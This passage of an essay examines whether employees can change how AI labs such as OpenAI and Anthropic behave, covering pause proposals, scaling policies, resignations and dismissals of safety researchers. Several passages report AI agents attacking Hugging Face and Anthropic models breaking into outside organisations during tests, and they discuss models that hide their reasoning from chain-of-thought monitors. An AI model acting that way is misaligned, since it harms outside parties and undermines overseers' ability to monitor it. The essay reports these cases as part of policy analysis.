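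Amodei still thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense. The models of the time couldn't deceive people well or act independently for long, so he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thought an extra year or two would be much more useful now. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he wanted companies to use the time to run their operations more carefully and to work on alignment, interpretability, and testing. He has a point about the early models, but people could also have used a pause in 2023 to train researchers and write laws, which didn't require more capable models.

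Altman replied that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Alberto reported that Hassabis supported the proposal too. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would do little about Amodei's fear of AI building better AI, because a company can use a model for research without releasing it.

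Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. It also pointed to the money involved, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and xAI had raised $20 billion to build more infrastructure. According to Alberto, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

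These replies partly change Carlsmith's answer to the argument for stopping. He wrote in 2025, when some people in the race seemed determined to continue regardless. A year later, the leaders of the four best-known American labs had all said they supported slowing down in some form. Support is easy to declare in public, and Musk's doubts about research suggest he didn't expect to do much. But a company that wanted to slow down had better reason than in 2025 to think its rivals might follow.

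In September, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to concentrate on safety, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and complained that without shared standards, a lab that slows down on its own can't know whether the others are doing the same.

Altman and Brockman offered a remedy on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" and raise the limits as safety methods improved. As Diario TI explains, labs would agree on thresholds of capability and show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which is low when a model predicts the next word of a text well. Its chief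 scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman also didn't say who would check that labs obeyed the limits or what would happen if a lab broke them.

Amodei published the second part of his essay on the same day. He now wanted a law that would let government agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. He didn't think companies could regulate themselves well enough.

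Anthropic has itself adopted a weaker version of the waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that makes later models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic had also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident forced the postponement. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for companies competing so closely.

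The delay is substantial for Anthropic. If the company were three months ahead, it would give up half its lead. The effect on everyone else is harder to see. If another lab is at the same level and keeps going, the world gets its next frontier model on time, and Anthropic has only made its own model safer. The delay gives the whole field more time only if Anthropic is ahead or its rivals also slow down. Anthropic also kept competing in other ways, releasing two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month as the essay, as the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* noted.

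Amodei continued to call a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he has not said what evidence would convince it. Carlsmith and Amodei agree that others would continue if Anthropic stopped, but they disagree about what the world should do. Carlsmith thinks nobody should build superintelligence yet if everyone can be made to wait, while Amodei thinks careful companies should keep going at a slower pace.

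Some critics wanted much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that AI safety experts thought Amodei's proposed law would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar responded that "Laws are better" than blog posts. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. If Congress passed and enforced it, no American company could legally take over the work that another had given up. An engineer at one of these labs could still say that someone in China would build superintelligence if she didn't, which is why the third step of Amodei's plan, which he expects to be among the hardest, matters so much to his case.

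## Can employees change what a lab does?

An engineer whom a lab could easily replace may still do good there if she can change how the company behaves. Since 2023, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have threatened to walk out, written safety policies, signed open letters and resigned in public, and the companies have sometimes changed course afterwards. How much credit the employees deserve depends on what the companies would have done without them.

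### The staff revolt at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Sutskever and Toner were among the four who voted to dismiss him. The nonprofit's board was using the power OpenAI's founders had given it.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever had changed sides and signed it too, leaving three directors opposed to Altman's return. The signatories told the directors that they lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", according to the text reproduced in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They also claimed the board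 had said that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. Altman was back by Wednesday, under a deal in which three of the four directors who had voted against him, including Sutskever and Toner, lost their seats.

The employees probably made the difference. Investors were also pressing the board, but the directors could hold out against them because the investors could not remove them and the board had no duty to protect their money. The directors could not, however, run a frontier lab with 23 people. The employees' threat to leave was easy to believe because Microsoft had offered to hire them all, and *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described the head of the software company Salesforce competing for them.

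Many of the signatories had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. They also had other reasons to object, since the board had explained very little and seemed to have no plan for what came next. It is unclear how many would have signed without a financial stake.

It's also unclear whether the staff were voting against safety. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, among other things. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in him, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. Whatever the directors' motives, the staff had used their power to defeat one of the main safeguards the founders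 had set up, the board's ability to dismiss the chief executive.

A worried minority could not easily do the same. About 97% of the staff signed, and the investors shared their goal. By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI had about 30 people working on AGI safety around this time, or roughly 4% of its employees. If all 30 had threatened to leave, OpenAI could have carried on without them, and most of them did not control anything its customers paid for.

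### The promise of computing power

OpenAI's safety researchers had a public promise to rely on. In July 2023 the company set up its superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had helped develop RLHF. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The team seems to have received far less. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI never delivered what it had promised. According to Quartz's summary of that report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. A team member quoted by OODA Loop said OpenAI often refused even a fraction of the promised amount. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

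Most of these sources are anonymous, and the pledge was vague enough that OpenAI could have claimed it meant to provide most of the computing power in later years. But Leike confirmed the basic complaint under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

The team did benefit from working inside OpenAI. In December 2023 it published an experiment in which a much weaker model supervised GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. Few researchers outside OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 in this way. But the team could not get computing power in amounts that would have inconvenienced the rest of the company, even though one of the team's leaders was a founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist.

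Sutskever's part in dismissing Altman can't have helped the safety team. Goldman (2024) noted that Sutskever seemed to disappear after Altman came back. A safety team whose leaders were on good terms with management might have done better, but it would still have depended on management's goodwill, because nobody outside OpenAI could check or enforce the pledge.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's staff tried to solve this problem by writing down in advance what the company would have to do. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic would test its models for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model had one of these abilities and the matching safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would hold back the model or pause training stronger ones.

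OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This is the best example of insiders at one lab influencing the others, but people outside the labs were also pushing for these policies. METR, then part of Christiano's ARC, had worked on the idea and was recommending it to every developer. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. DeepMind's version came out days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to produce similar policies. Such policies would probably have appeared without Anthropic's example, though they might have come later and been vaguer.

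The policy also affected what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any earlier model had, because it couldn't rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. The company might have added some of these protections anyway, but employees who wanted them could now cite a rule.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer promise to stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It also said governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It replaced the pledge with public safety goals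 and regular reports on the risks of its models.

The argument about rivals is serious, but Anthropic also had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. That year Hubinger defended policies of this kind partly because they specify when a lab must stop. Outsiders may learn something new from the reports, but the reports don't oblige Anthropic to do anything when a model turns out to be dangerous.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) cites the lost pledge as one example of safety policies giving way to competition. Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026, first training Claude to use computers and later leading a team that built research infrastructure. In his account, the company began by doubting whether it should do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see pushing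 towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He was disturbed by how strong a case people had to make for any decision that might cause Anthropic to fall behind.

He also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit because, later in 2026, it delayed its next pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety, though its policy no longer required a pause. So a company can slow down without having promised to. But anyone who joined in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to stop was relying on a promise that lasted less than two more years.

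### Resignations and exit agreements

Leike wrote in the thread quoted by Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be "the best place in the world to do this research". He left in the same week as Sutskever, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He told his remaining colleagues that he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

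Instead OpenAI dissolved his team, and many of those colleagues left too. By August, nearly half the staff working on AGI safety had gone, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI did set up the board's Safety and Security Committee within two weeks of Leike's resignation. Altman was a member at first but stepped down that September, when the committee became more independent and got the power to delay releases. The resignations probably hastened this, since OpenAI badly needed to answer the criticism.

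People who leave a lab in protest may go on to join or start another company developing advanced AI. Leike continued his research at Anthropic, a competitor. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build superintelligent AI that is safe.

Kokotajlo had resigned a month before Leike because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He got a more definite result. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the terms, and Piper then published company documents with his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees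 that it would not take away their shares and released most of them from the promise.

Without Kokotajlo and Piper, the terms would probably have survived much longer, because other people had signed them and kept quiet. The publicity also reached Anthropic, which had used similar terms with some departing employees and began removing them that June.

This is the clearest case of people changing a lab by leaving it, but the demand was unusually easy to meet. Letting people speak did OpenAI little harm and gave no competitor an advantage. The old terms also looked unfair to people who had no opinion about AI. An employee who wants her company to stop training a model is asking it to give up far more, and she can't show the public a document that settles the argument.

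Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 had no such effect. He worked on safeguards, and *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that he was one of several safety researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week. He warned that "the world is in peril" and said he had often seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, but he did not ask Anthropic for any particular change. About two weeks later, the company published the policy without the pledge to pause.

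### From the July letter to Coxon's resignation

By July 2026 far more employees were willing to speak. In a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", they wrote that society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight, and that competition made it hard for any company to do this alone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts more than 1,100 signatories and says they wanted the American government to support tools for slowing down. Nolan reports more than 1,300.

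The statement is hard to describe as employees pressuring their bosses, because some of the bosses signed it. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* names Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories were mainly asking somebody else to make slowing down possible, so signing required little of them and didn't commit their companies to anything. It still showed politicians that worry about the pace of AI was common inside the labs.

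The training pauses that followed had a more obvious cause. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had found that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Both companies would have had strong reasons to stop and investigate even if nobody had signed anything.

Employees had more influence over how much the public learned about the attack. OpenAI's leaders agreed to let METR investigate, but they wanted to keep the company's technical secrets from outsiders. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry and put him on the team that worked with METR, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. METR would probably have published something without him, but it might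 have contained less.

Jacob Coxon, then at Anthropic, was shocked by METR's report and resigned days later, on 8 September. In a thread, he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He asked other researchers whether they really wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind, according to the translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He did not expect his resignation to slow the race, as Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* notes, but he hoped to add another insider's voice to the warnings.

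By Lichtenberg's figures, more than 100 million people or accounts viewed Coxon's thread within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about a million for Sharma's. Leike was much more senior and said much the same thing. Lichtenberg suggests Coxon found a more receptive public because Americans had turned against the data centres AI companies were building. In one recent poll, 64% said building them quickly was not a good thing. He also raises the possibility of a cascade, in which people take a claim, true or false, more seriously because so many others are repeating it.

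Both are plausible, but the attack on Hugging Face is a simpler explanation. People who complain about electricity bills don't necessarily fear extinction, whereas a group of AI agents had just broken into a company without being asked to. Coxon also had support that Leike lacked. Hubinger and Marks agreed with parts of what he said while still working at Anthropic, and their colleague Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate". It is much harder for a company to dismiss a former employee as disgruntled when the head of its alignment research partly agrees with him.

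Politicians responded within about two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention that grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier four days after Coxon's thread.

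Coxon may have affected the timing of that essay, but Amodei had already signed the July statement. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The leaders were already moving towards saying this in public, and Coxon helped them say it and made it harder for them to back down.

He had less effect on the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the resignation, "We can't pause", because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* noted that senators were still calling for action, and Amodei was still asking for a law. The resignation affected what politicians were willing to say before it led to any new requirements for companies.

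### Talking to outsiders

Korbak had stayed at OpenAI to press for change. On 1 October, the company dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

All three were concerned with the *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that current AI models write out before answering a hard question. Researchers can read these steps for signs of deception or a dangerous plan. OpenAI's staff had used them to work out what the company's agents were doing when they attacked Hugging Face. A model that did more of its reasoning internally might be more capable, but it would be harder to monitor. Over the summer, Balesni drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. He says that he had permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and that he removed OpenAI's secrets first.

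On 1 September a news site reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it stronger but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. Its investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt. He and the three researchers deny leaking anything. Wang says the company gave her a different reason, which was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says this was an accident and that she reported it at once.

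OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In the statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a serious breach beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has good reason to protect the design of its models, which a rival or a foreign government could exploit, and the researchers had good reason to talk to the people investigating OpenAI.

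Other employees may become more cautious whichever side is telling the truth. The three wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies that the dismissals had discouraged people from speaking freely, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations. They may also remember Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

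The three researchers got part of what they wanted. OpenAI said it agreed with them about keeping models easy to monitor, and that this needed an industry-wide commitment. It also disclosed a trial in which people from METR and Redwood had worked inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had removed some of the findings METR could share. Altman had already promised in September to admit outside evaluators, so the three can't claim all the credit. The week they were dismissed, news broke that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had quit. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he argued labs should operate like nuclear plants.

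Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks people should object to what AI companies do much more often. *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* argues that objections from staff, journalists and outside experts have achieved a lot for the effort involved. He says that many people at the labs want to do the right thing, and that the companies are afraid of losing employees who decide they are working for the "bad guys".

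His test case is a federal AI bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated privately in 2026. Under the draft, the government could halt a model's training only if the commerce secretary persuaded one court in Washington that the danger was imminent and that nothing milder would work. The order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also override much of the states' legislation, including parts of California's law. After the draft leaked, critics attacked it fiercely. Amodei admitted Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company said it would rewrite the section on state laws.

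The outside pressure partly worked, since Anthropic is unlikely to have offered to rewrite the bill so soon if nobody had seen it. But Wiblin says the promised changes would still not let a state halt a dangerous model. Anthropic also had a respectable reason to limit the government's power, because parts of the Trump administration had been openly hostile to the company. Wiblin asked Anthropic's employees to keep objecting, but nobody outside the company knows how many did.

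People can put pressure on a lab without working there. Even before his November essay, Amodei claimed that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices when recruits mention them. In 2024 he told an interviewer that after five such messages, a competitor "gets really sick of it" (Sukheja, *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*). If he is right, an engineer with several offers can have some influence over every company she turns down by telling it why.

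### What the job does to the person

An employee who joins a lab to change it may come to share its views instead. If her shares are worth millions, she has a financial motive to believe that the company is doing good. Her friends probably work there, and most of them believe it too.

Psychologists have good evidence that a personal stake affects how people interpret information. In an experiment published in 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of students read the same case file and negotiate over a lawsuit about a road accident. When students learned which side they were on before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Students could also earn money by correctly guessing what a judge would award, but those who knew their side from the start still leaned towards guesses that favoured it. People who join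 a lab likewise know which side they are on before they read each new paper about AI risk.

There is similar evidence from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices, and found that industry-funded ones reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than the rest. Companies may fund and publish the studies that suit them, so the scientists haven't necessarily deceived themselves. Neither study is about people who think their employer's product could kill everyone, and that fear might make them more careful, or give them more to rationalize.

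Nobody seems to have measured whether working at an AI lab changes how dangerous people think AI is. A good study would ask people about the danger before they joined and again some years later, and compare them with people who had turned down similar offers. Surveys of current employees can't answer the question, because the worried ones may leave. Suppose a lab employs 100 people who fear AI and 100 who don't, and that each year 20% of the worried and 10% of the others quit. After three years, 51 worried people and 73 others remain, so the worried share has fallen from 50% to 41% without anyone changing their mind.

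The available evidence doesn't suggest that people at Anthropic stop believing AI is dangerous. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is no lower than the estimates of machine learning researchers in general. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. These figures are evidence against the simple theory that people who are paid to build AI persuade themselves it's safe. They don't show that the job makes people more afraid, because the questions were not identical and Anthropic's founders were worried before they started the company.

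Zarkesh describes a subtler change, to his own reasoning. Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier by saying that it can't trust its competitors to lead, so an employee who came to think better of OpenAI would have to think worse of her own work. Zarkesh believes this gave both him and the company a reason to keep a low opinion of its rivals. He found it "deeply unsettling" to consider that work he was proud of might have made the world worse, and he says he didn't see how motivated his reasoning had been until he left. Coxon similarly wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think nobody else will act responsibly.

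If Zarkesh is right, asking lab employees how much they fear AI is a poor way to find out whether the job has biased them. Asking what they think of other labs, and what would persuade them that their own should stop, would work better. An employee who believes that AI is dangerous and that every rival is worse has a reason both to work hard and to stay. That belief may also be true, which makes it hard for someone inside the lab to examine.

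Limits on speech make the problem worse, because employees who can't discuss their work with outsiders get fewer chances to hear a good objection to it. Carlsmith negotiated the right to write freely about most subjects before he joined Anthropic, but few new recruits could do the same. Zarkesh used to describe Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind" while he worked there, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*. He now urges his former colleagues to spend more time with people elsewhere in the industry.

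Money is the easiest influence to reduce. It's harder to give up one's friends, or the belief that the last three years of one's life did some good. Kokotajlo showed that he could give up most of his wealth, and Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that Coxon pledged in November 2026 to donate his equity. Nobody can plausibly say that Coxon is protecting his fortune.

### Good reasons to change one's mind

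People inside labs also learn things that ought to change their minds. Someone who joined in 2021 expecting a capable language model to be impossible to direct would have seen RLHF make models follow ordinary instructions fairly well, and might reasonably have become less worried about that problem. She might also have found the lab's decision-makers more thoughtful than she expected. If she now disagrees with her old friends outside the lab, it may be because she knows more than they do.

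When a researcher changes her view after joining a lab, critics can't dismiss the new view just because she is well paid, but they can ask what evidence supports it. Anyone can check whether published experiments support her. Outsiders have to take her word for it if she cites her chief executive's good character or results that only employees may see, and then her shares in the company are a fair reason for caution. She is most convincing when her new opinion is inconvenient for her employer, as Hubinger's was when he said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

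People who leave are not neutral either. Zarkesh became much more critical of Anthropic over three months in which he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. Those people have their own opinions and interests, and having given up a job at Anthropic, he has a reason to believe he was right to leave. He also came to think better of Altman in those months, and he called OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures a "true olive branch". His judgment may have improved, or he may have adopted the views of his new company as he once adopted those of his old one.
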